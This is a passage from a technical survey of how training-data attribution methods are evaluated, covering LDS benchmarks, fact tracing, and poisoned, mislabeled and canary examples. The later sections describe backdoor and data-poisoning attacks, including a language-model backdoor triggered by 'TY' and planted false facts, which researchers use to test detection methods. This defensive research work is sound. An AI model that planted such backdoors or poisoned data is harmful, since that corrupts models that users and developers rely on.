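The other substitute measures the real effect of retraining, but on a model small enough to retrain. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its attribution method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns small adjustments to the internal activations, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset of the data. It then searches for a short list of influential examples that explain how these adjustments change the output on a query.

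They computed the LDS with 256 subsets, each containing about 30% of the data, and 500 queries:

| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep (trained text encoder) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE (general text encoder) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

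STRIDE came first at every model size and took 9.9 hours for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGRA. STRIDE's training includes a penalty that pushes the effects of subsets to add up, an assumption built into the LDS. Without the penalty, its LDS on the largest model fell to 0.092.

It is less clear how close the targets are to full retraining. By the rule of thumb above, training 256 models of the largest size from scratch, each on 30% of the tokens, would take one H100 about 11 months. Dagli and colleagues report using a machine with a single H100, so either the subset models came from elsewhere or they probably had much less training. They also say that direct checks by retraining are feasible in their additional experiments on small image classifiers, which suggests that the language-model targets were less direct.

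These models also allow a second comparison between the LDS and the tail-patch score, and the two disagreed. One step on STRIDE's top examples changed the log-probability per token by almost the same amount as a step on random examples, with differences between −0.0125 and +0.0055. The difference was negative in 10 of 12 cases. Dagli and colleagues read negative values as a success, but by their formula, a negative value means that the random examples helped more. The steps may have been too small to show anything, since they used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001.

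Fine-tuning takes even less compute, because each run starts from an already trained model and uses far less text. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 500 million parameters on four collections of instructions or conversations. STRIDE had the highest LDS on two of them and AirRep on the other two, although one of AirRep's wins was measured on only five subsets. A small version of GTE scored below 0.02 on three collections, where LoGRA scored 0.07 to 0.13, but GTE had beaten LoGRA on the largest pretrained model. A ranking of methods from fine-tuning may therefore not hold for pretraining.

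Retraining is practical when only fine-tuning has to be repeated, so attributions can be checked directly. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, put altered facts into the fine-tuning data, for instance by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name and retraining made the model repeat the false facts less often, and attribution methods reduced the repetition more than the simpler baselines did. This test covers only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether a method would find the pretraining documents that supplied most of a model's knowledge.

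### Do results carry over to larger models?

The effect of a change in the data, the attribution scores, and the ranking of attribution methods could each carry over from a small model to a large one. The evidence is best for the first. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order with 57-million-parameter models as with 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This held on some tasks even when the small models did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters still agreed well with the large ones on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering sets. This weaker agreement matters for attribution because many queries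 are factual questions.

The changes to the data were also very large. Training on Wikipedia instead of another source alters almost every document, whereas an attribution score concerns a single document. Agreement was weaker for some individual test questions too, particularly in SQuAD, which matters because attribution usually deals with individual queries.

The relevant test for attribution scores is whether scores computed on a small model predict a larger model's outputs after retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a model 1,000 times smaller. For language models, they ran a less direct test of whether scores from a small model could select good training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit began to shrink once the small model used about four times less compute,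 a much smaller gap than in the other experiments.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, did run the LDS test on a language model. They were interested in outsiders who can't inspect a company's model and have to attribute its outputs with a model of their own. They computed TRAK scores on various stand-ins and compared them with the outputs of the target model, retrained on 50 subsets:

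| Target | Model used for the scores | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2-style model for children's stories | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9 | tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size. A deeper version of ResNet-9 had almost as many parameters as ResNet-18 but scored only 0.277. Training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so models with similar outputs can still be poor substitutes for each other in training-data attribution.

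In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed scores on GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on the data in question. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. At least for this task, scores can reach that LDS without any information about how fine-tuning changed the model. The near tie between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that DistilGPT2 can stand in for GPT-2. The target model also had only 124 million parameters, and testing a larger one would require retraining it many times, which the stand-in is meant to avoid.

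There is little evidence on whether the ranking of methods carries over from small models to large ones. In the STRIDE experiments, the order stayed the same from 286 to 897 million parameters, but GTE overtook LoGRA at 1.38 billion. A benchmark on small models can reasonably eliminate methods that fail badly, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two methods with similar scores for use on a model a hundred times larger.

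### Choosing a method's settings without retraining

Retraining is also the usual way to choose an attribution method's settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA on an MNIST classifier, an image network and GPT-2, and computed the LDS with 50 retrained models. Most methods were sensitive to some of their settings. For one version of influence functions, increasing the damping strength from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings also varied between tasks. Scores from a checkpoint after five passes over the data worked best on the MNIST classifier but poorly on the image network.

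Settings can also interact. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that TRAK got worse when it compressed gradients less. Wang and colleagues found that less compression helps if the damping is strong enough. When one method outperforms another in a published comparison, the reason may therefore be better tuning, especially if the competitor ran with its default settings.

To choose the damping strength λ without retraining, they asked when a little more damping would raise the LDS. Let g be the gradient of the query's output and F the average, over all training examples, of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which serves as an approximate Hessian. Define

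$$t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}.$$

Wang and colleagues proved that, for a version of the LDS based on Pearson's correlation, more damping improves the score as long as ξ is smaller than a second quantity. That quantity depends on the outputs of retrained models, so they replaced it with a constant, 0.5. They average ξ over a sample of queries and pick the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5. ξ approaches 1 when λ is so large that differences in curvature no longer matter. In their experiments, ξ changed sharply around 0.5, so thresholds of 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well.

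The procedure needs only gradients from the finished model. Wang and colleagues checked it against the real LDS in six settings: four with small MNIST models, one with an image network, and one with a model that generates piano music. The chosen λ was generally much better than no damping and often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although they had derived it for influence functions. Simple rules based on a fixed percentile of F's eigenvalues did not work consistently.

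The threshold of 0.5 comes from these experiments, not from the proof. The rule covers only damping, so other influential choices, such as which checkpoint to use, still need another method. The rule is also designed to achieve a high LDS, which may not suit someone who wants only the top few documents. The six settings used to test it did not include a text model, although GPT-2 was used in the sensitivity study.

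## Facts and properties with a known source in the training data

Researchers can make sure before training that only certain documents could teach the model a given fact, rather than retraining it afterwards to find out which documents mattered. For example, they might invent a town and a name for its mayor, write ten documents that mention both, and add these to the training data. If the trained model can name the mayor, it must have learned the name from those documents, so a good attribution method should rank them above all others. This gives researchers a known answer for testing *fact tracing*, the search for the documents that taught a model a fact. The test takes a single training run, and researchers can compare any number of methods on the same model by their recall.

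The reasoning holds only if the model couldn't produce the fact before training, learned it during training, and couldn't have inferred it from other documents. Real facts often don't meet these conditions.

### FTRACE and its uncertain labels

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built an early benchmark called FTRACE in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Its main part, FTRACE-TREx, uses real facts and takes its training data from TREx, a collection of encyclopedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. The researchers looked for facts that a pretrained language model couldn't complete, blanked out the subject or object in the sentences that state them, and fine-tuned the model to fill the gaps. The 31,479 queries are short template sentences about the same facts. The correct sources for each query are the training examples that state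 its fact, 83 on average, counting the same sentence with a different gap as a separate example.

Scoring all 1.5 million examples would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a smaller set that always included the correct examples. BM25 still had higher precision than both TracIn and representation similarity.

That result is hard to interpret, because the labels may not identify the examples that taught the model the fact. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 10% before fine-tuning, it fails the query and the fact counts as new, but it may need only a little more training to get the answer right. The labeled sentences then have little effect for any method to detect. A model can also learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, but the labels mostly cover sentences that state the fact outright. A method that found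 the Honolulu sentence would lose points, while BM25 suits the labels well because it searches for shared words. Removal experiments on FTRACE-TREx, which a later section covers, give further reason to doubt the labels.

The labels only partly explain TracIn's poor result. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that TracIn missed sentences that state the right fact but have a different word missing, probably because examples with the same missing word produce similar gradients.

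To get cleaner labels, Akyürek and colleagues also made a synthetic version with 5,000 invented entities. Each has a number and four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and its source often spell the same entity differently. The attribution methods did much better against BM25 on this version, especially when the wording varied.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

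BM25 has beaten gradient methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and lost to them on others, including the fact task in *DATE-LM*. These benchmarks differ in their documents, their questions and the way the model learns the facts, so it is hard to say why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in which they can change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts:

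- *Function bindings* are made-up functions that return the same value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7, and both names are new symbols in the model's vocabulary. The training documents include tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated test files. None of them uses the wording of the query, "The output of f7(67) is".
- *Routing rules* say how a depot sorts objects into two queues. A document might list eight suitcases and explain that those with a red strap go to the Birch queue and the others to Cedar. The query asks about a "valise", a word that the training documents never use, with a new combination of properties.

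Most experiments used 50 facts and between 1 and 50 differently worded documents per fact. For a fact with N documents, the measure is Recall@N, so a perfect ranking always scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. Another version of the function experiments adds as many distractors as there are real documents. Each distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording but concerns another function, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7".

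Before testing any method, Yu and colleagues checked that the models had learned the facts. Without distractors, accuracy on the functions was 89% with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. The models did little better than chance with one document per routing rule, so those experiments use at least three documents per rule.

The recall of the standard methods was as follows, with averages over different values of N in the last two columns:

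| Method | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 | With distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

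TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Much of this drop comes from how strongly TRAK compresses the gradients. With 32 times as many dimensions, it still found half of the documents when each fact had 50.

Increasing N also changes more than redundancy. As N rises from 1 to 50, the pool of documents grows from 50 to 2,500 while the amount of training stays about the same, so the model sees each document only four times instead of 200. Yu and colleagues report that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact, but EK-FAC is an exception. Its recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when they doubled the number of facts to 100.

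The distractors may also be more relevant than intended. The line about g7 ends with v7, the correct answer to the query about f7, and trains the model to give that answer after the same opening words. Some of its estimated influence could therefore be real. The benchmark counts this influence as an error because the line is not about f7, which is reasonable if the goal is to find the source of the fact but not if it is to predict the effect of removing the line.

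### Dilution across tokens

BM25 can find the documents because the name f7 occurs only in documents about f7. Yu and colleagues asked why gradient methods miss this evidence, even though they also have access to it. A document's influence score is roughly the sum of its tokens' scores divided by its length. In a typical document, only a few tokens express the fact, and the other tokens' scores can outweigh theirs, which Yu and colleagues call *dilution*.

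To see how large the effect can be, suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which five state the fact and score 5 each, while the rest have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The five relevant tokens add 25 to the document's total, but the random scores in two such documents typically differ in total by about 22. One unrelated document in eight would therefore outrank the correct one, or about 300 in a pool of 2,450. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document gives the correct document about 3.7 and an unrelated one about 2.1, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

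The usual training loss makes the problem worse. Language models train on the cross-entropy, $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$, where p is the model's probability for the token that actually comes next. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivatives with respect to p are $-\frac1p$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{nlo}}.$$

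Both gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by a factor that shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of a token. If the model predicts v7 with probability 0.99 and a filler word with probability 0.5, the factor is 0.01 for v7 and 0.5 for the filler word. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute less to the score as the model learns the fact better.

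TRAK computes its gradients from the log-odds, but then multiplies each document's score by the average of 1 − p, which partly restores the problem. In the experiments with distractors, this factor was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had memorized, and almost 0.2 for the distractors. This difference is enough to rank a distractor first for every query.

Yu and colleagues computed the document gradients from the negative log-odds and scored each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. For Grad-Dot on one model trained with distractors, the new loss alone raised recall from 0.01 to 0.35, the top-ten average alone raised it to 0.30, and together they raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for Grad-Dot. With the new loss, the answer token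 on the function task was 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring tokens as in the documents overall, whereas with cross-entropy it was hardly more common.

Most of the gain with distractors came from no longer penalizing long documents. A distractor is about 12 tokens long and a real document about 240, so dividing by length favors the distractors. When Yu and colleagues kept the new loss and added up all token scores without dividing by length, Grad-Dot's average recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85. The top-ten average raised it further, to 0.99.

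The changes also did not solve the routing rules. EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55 on them, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. The choice of ten tokens is also weak, because someone who doesn't know the true sources has no obvious way to choose the number. The new loss has better support, since it also helped in removal experiments on FTRACE-TREx.

### Anti-documents and disguised questions

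Rare names make it easy to trace a fact to its source with a text search. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tries to make such searches less effective with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist. Each article has several variants. Some are paraphrases, and others are new texts built around the facts that the test questions ask for. Both count as correct sources because they preserve those facts. *Anti-documents* keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but omit or change the facts that answer the questions. If a question asks who the mayor of an invented town is, an anti-document might describe the town's market square and history without naming the mayor. Methods that only match topics will rank this document highly, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

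Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of nine open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on these texts. They then asked short questions about the articles, both plainly and in four disguises: with content words swapped for unrelated ones, inside a role-play, surrounded by filler text, or in an indirect form. Recall@10 here is the lenient kind, the percentage of responses with at least one correct source in the top ten:

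| Question | Best text-retrieval baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Swapped words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Filler text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The comparison favors the baselines in one way, because Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven separately for each model and type of question. But ScoringModel, a small network that learns to match responses to their sources, also has an advantage, because it was trained on responses about 80% of the articles before being tested on the rest. Someone investigating an ordinary language model rarely has thousands of answers with known sources to train on.

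SteerFuse needs no such training. It combines text similarity with a measure of whether the model's internal state, while processing a document, points toward the words of the answer. On average, the combination beat the better of its two parts by only 2 points, so the internal evidence added little to the text search. The internal evidence helped more when the disguise swapped words, where text similarity is least reliable.

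The comparison includes neither influence functions nor BM25, so these results don't show whether influence functions can tell a source from an anti-document. Li and colleagues also look for documents that support the response, which is closer to finding corroboration than to finding what contributed to it, and they warn that a high rank is not a definite causal claim. The anti-documents appear to have been part of the models' training text too. If a model repeats an altered fact from one of them, that anti-document is the source, but the benchmark would still count it as wrong.

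### Taking a property out of the corpus

Invented facts test whether a method can find something that researchers added. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead removed something that was already there and retrained to check that the model had learned it from the removed text. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens and proceeded in four steps:

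1. Find every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate these sentences from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train a full model on the whole corpus and a filtered model on the rest alone.
3. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. For these items, check whether an attribution method ranks the removed sentences at the top.

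Each grammar item is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model gets it right by assigning the correct sentence a higher probability. For attribution, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. They then measured *Precision@10*, the percentage of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that have the property:

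| Test pair | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

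Filtering reduced accuracy to about chance (50%) or below for every pattern except "there are few". For that pattern, the filter may have missed some sentences, or the pattern may be easy to learn from related ones. Step 3 discards the items that the filtered model still gets right, which can leave few items. The results for "anymore" are based on 33 items, and those for "there are few" on 69. The full model was barely better than chance on the questions with "which", so there was little ability to trace.

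K-FAC came first on all four patterns. BM25 reached 100% on "himself" because subtracting the two scores leaves it little to search for except that word.

### Weak results on facts

Sindlinger and colleagues took facts from BEAR, a test with multiple-choice questions such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They used one model trained on openly licensed text and one trained on Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together at least ten times in the training text. For each fact that the model trained on the full text had learned, they removed every sentence that mentions both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the entities, unless that entity was too common.

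This reduced accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model. Precision@10 was also low, at 35% and 26% with the best method.

The design works less well here than for grammar because it is unclear how many of the facts were lost due to the filtering. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but its accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. With less text about Warsaw, for example, the model may be less likely to name it as the capital of another country. Training noise could also explain the gains, since the two models trained on their data in different orders and with only one seed. If noise caused most of the gains, it probably caused a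 similar number of losses, and many of the 261 facts would have no known source in the removed text.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant to the query. For grammar, they often contained part of the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a short text more weight.

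A sentence that mentions only one entity counted as a miss, even though Sindlinger and colleagues had removed many such sentences. Removing some of them may have contributed to the filtered model's loss of the fact, so the low precision partly reflects a strict definition of success. But nobody retrained the model with only these indirectly relevant sentences removed, so the possibility that they helped is only a judgment about their content.

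### Distinctive wording and heavy fine-tuning

Invented facts may be easier to trace by wording than real ones. Searching for a made-up name finds its documents directly, whereas "Paris" appears in many texts that don't say what it is the capital of. When *FASTTRACK* paraphrased the queries in FTRACE-TREx, BM25's precision and recall both dropped sharply. CATT changes the wording around a function's name but has to keep the name itself, so BM25's near-perfect recall there doesn't mean that a text search would find the sources of ordinary knowledge.

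Fine-tuning on a small set of documents is also very different from pretraining, where a document is one of millions and the model may see it only once. In CATT, the models trained on the same short texts between 4 and 200 times and lost much of their general knowledge. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions and to 19.7% with distractors.

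The difference could make tracing harder in pretraining, but it could also ease some of the problems seen in CATT. The factor 1 − p nearly eliminates a token's gradient only when the model predicts that token almost perfectly, which is common in documents seen 200 times and less common in those seen once. The switch to log-odds may therefore improve attribution less for pretraining data than it did for the invented functions.

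## Poisoned, mislabeled and canary examples as known causes

Researchers can also create a known cause by altering examples already in the training data. They might relabel some pictures of cats as "dog", or add a red square to fifty pictures and label them all "airplane". They then train a model and check whether an attribution method finds the altered examples. This works for classifiers as well as language models, whereas invented facts mainly suit language models. Training a second model on the unaltered data shows whether the alterations as a group caused the behavior, but not how much each altered example contributed.

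### Wrong labels and self-influence

Many tests with wrong labels use no separate query. They rank the training examples by *self-influence*, which is an example's attribution score for the model's output on that same example. For influence functions, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

A model would recognize most correctly labeled cats even if they were left out of training, because it learns from thousands of other cats. When a cat is mislabeled "dog", those other cats train the model to predict "cat", so it can fit the wrong label only by learning it from that example. Mislabeled examples should therefore have high self-influence.

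Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) use this test in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. They flip some of the labels, rank the examples by self-influence and compute the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random flipped example ranks above a random clean one. A random ranking gives 0.5. For neural networks, TRAK did much better than chance, and most other methods did somewhat better than chance. Grad-Cos did no better than chance even for logistic regression, where Grad-Dot did very well.

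The cosine between a gradient and itself is always 1, so Grad-Cos gives every example the same self-influence. Under Grad-Dot, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, which tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. Grad-Dot can therefore find wrong labels without comparing different examples, so finding them is not evidence that it can connect a training example to a different query.

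Detecting mislabeled examples is a more relevant test of attribution when methods rank training examples by their effect on predictions for a separate set with verified labels. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues trained an image network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabeled, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 verified ones. Of the images in TracIn's top tenth, 83% had wrong labels when they attributed the logit of the correct class, compared with 54% when they attributed the loss.

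### Why base rates matter

Precision in the top tenth of the ranking is 83%, but someone checking labels may care more about recall, the share of all wrong labels found in that tenth. Recall is 42%, compared with 10% for random inspection. A perfect ranking would reach only 50%, because there are twice as many wrong labels as inspected images.

The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the *base rate*, the share of examples that are altered. When Li and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 40%, TracIn's AUPRC rose from 0.33 to 0.80. But the score of a random ranking rose from 0.05 to 0.40, so TracIn fell from more than six times the random score to twice it.

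When altered examples are rare, the AUC can be very high even if most of the top-ranked examples are clean. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, studied an attack with 50 malicious sentences among 67,349 clean ones. A method that flagged 90% of the malicious sentences and 1% of the clean ones would flag 45 malicious and 673 clean sentences, a precision of 6%. If a fifth of the sentences were malicious and the total stayed the same, it would flag about 12,130 malicious and 540 clean sentences, a precision of 96%. Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve, because the curve plots only the 90% against the 1%. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

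### Poisons that can replace one another

In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes training examples to make the model behave in a certain way. A *backdoor* is a poisoning attack that links the behavior to a trigger, such as a red square in the corner of an image, and leaves the model's other behavior intact. To test an attribution method, a researcher queries it with a test image that has the trigger, paired with the attacker's label. The method should rank the poisoned training images first.

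In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored every image with influence functions. Only two of the 20 poisons ranked in the top 190. They then removed images one at a time, including every poison, and retrained the network after each removal. The leave-one-out effects of many poisons were nearly as small as those of ordinary images. They appear to have trained only one model per removal, so training noise may have hidden some differences. Even so, more accurate estimates of these effects would probably not have solved the problem, because when one poison is removed, the others can take its place.

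Another of their experiments, with 50 poisons, shows this. Removing up to half of the training data at random, and with it up to about half of the poisons, did not weaken the attack. If the attack works whenever at least 15 of the 50 poisons are present, every poison has a leave-one-out effect of zero, like each of the ten copies of the page about the moon.

A single poison matters when exactly 14 of the others are present. That happens in about 12% of random subsets with 30% of the data, but in 0.1% of random subsets with half of the data. Lin and colleagues' method therefore averages the effect of adding an example over subsets of many sizes. With about 2,500 retrained models, it found 59% of the 20 poisons, and 95% of the images it selected were poisoned. On the task with 50 poisons, it found 54% with subsets of varied sizes and 3% with subsets of about half of the data, although the half-size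 experiment also used fewer models.

### GAS and the length of gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that gradients can identify poisoned examples without hundreds of retraining runs. They began with a deliberately easy case, training networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros were split almost evenly between "frog" and "airplane" when given a new zero, while those trained with them always classified it as "airplane". The added zeros were therefore clearly responsible for that classification.

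Hammoudeh and Lowd tried four standard methods, including influence functions and TracIn, and none consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples. The networks learned the zeros so easily that their loss was usually several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. A low loss usually means a short gradient, which lowers an example's score because these methods multiply by the gradient's length. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the *low-loss penalty*.

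Their remedy is to *renormalize* the gradients by dividing each one by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives *GAS* (gradient aggregated similarity), which is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla L(z_m,w_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z_q,w_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla L(z_m,w_{t_i})\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(z_q,w_{t_i})\rVert}.$$

Suppose a zero has a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, while a frog has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.05. If the query's gradient has length 1, the dot products are 0.009 for the zero and 0.1 for the frog, so the frog ranks higher. After renormalization, the scores are 0.9 and 0.05. In the experiment, renormalizing raised the AUPRC of the standard methods by up to 25 times, and GAS did best.

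GAS and a version that rescales each layer separately were then tested on four published attacks on speech, image and text models. Both methods found the poisons almost perfectly in the speech attack and in the text attack with 50 malicious sentences. They also found most of the poisons in both image attacks, where the original methods did much worse.

Finding poisons shows that a method can identify a small group of examples with a large joint effect. Ordinary predictions may depend on many small effects, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran a top-removal test on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Removing the examples ranked highest by renormalized scores caused at least as many errors on the query as removing those ranked highest by the original scores, so the benefit of renormalizing is not limited to planted poisons. But renormalized scores don't estimate the size of an effect, because they discard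 gradient length, and an example with a longer gradient moves the model further.

### Canaries

A *canary* is a unique sequence that researchers insert into data so that they can recognize its effect later. *ContextLeak* (2025), a study of leaks from private examples in a model's prompt, uses random hexadecimal characters, strings of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". In an attribution test, the query could be the first half of a random string, and the output could be the probability that the model assigns to the second half. If only one training document contains the string, no other document can substitute for it, which avoids the problem Lin and colleagues encountered with poisons.

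The test makes sense only if the model learned the canary. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) recommends drawing canaries at random from a larger pool and using the rest of the pool for comparison. *Exposure* measures, in bits, how much better the model fits an inserted canary than the unused ones. A canary that ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10 bits. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), the canaries were images of random noise, and some reached the maximum exposure of 10 after only two insertions.

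Canary tests measure privacy and memorization, and they can establish that there is an effect to attribute. They are less useful for comparing attribution methods on text, because a text search finds canaries easily, as it does made-up names.

### Backdoors and false facts in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran three such tests on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed clean instructions with harmful examples, with backdoored examples whose prompts began with "TY", or with false facts that replaced "Ag", the symbol for silver, with "Na", the symbol for sodium. After fine-tuning on the backdoor data, Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's kind of response to 99.5% of prompts with the trigger, compared with none after fine-tuning on clean data. The AUPRC for this model was:

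| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | Silver as "Na" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of altered examples | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence functions | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| LESS (cosine of rescaled gradients) | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| LoGRA | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every method except RepT performed at chance on the backdoor. RepT, the paper's own method, describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the start of the response. It compares these descriptions by cosine similarity.

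RepT's perfect score on the backdoor is less impressive than it looks. The poisoned prompts start with "TY", and the model's internal state at the end of the prompt may just reflect that. A text search for "TY" would probably do very well too, but the comparison included only gradient-based methods.

### Telling causes from odd examples

Altered examples are often outliers, so a detector of unusual examples can pass many of these tests without measuring influence. Tests can guard against this by planting several causes at once and requiring the method to identify the one behind the query. Lin and colleagues ran three attacks on the same CIFAR-10 model, each with 20 poisons and the trigger in a different place. SCAn, an outlier detector, put nearly all the poisons in one group along with many clean images. Their own method picked out the attack that matched the query, with a precision of 96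 to 97%. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses a different trigger for each class and counts only poisons from the query's class as correct. The paper's method found nearly all of them, while influence-based methods did poorly.

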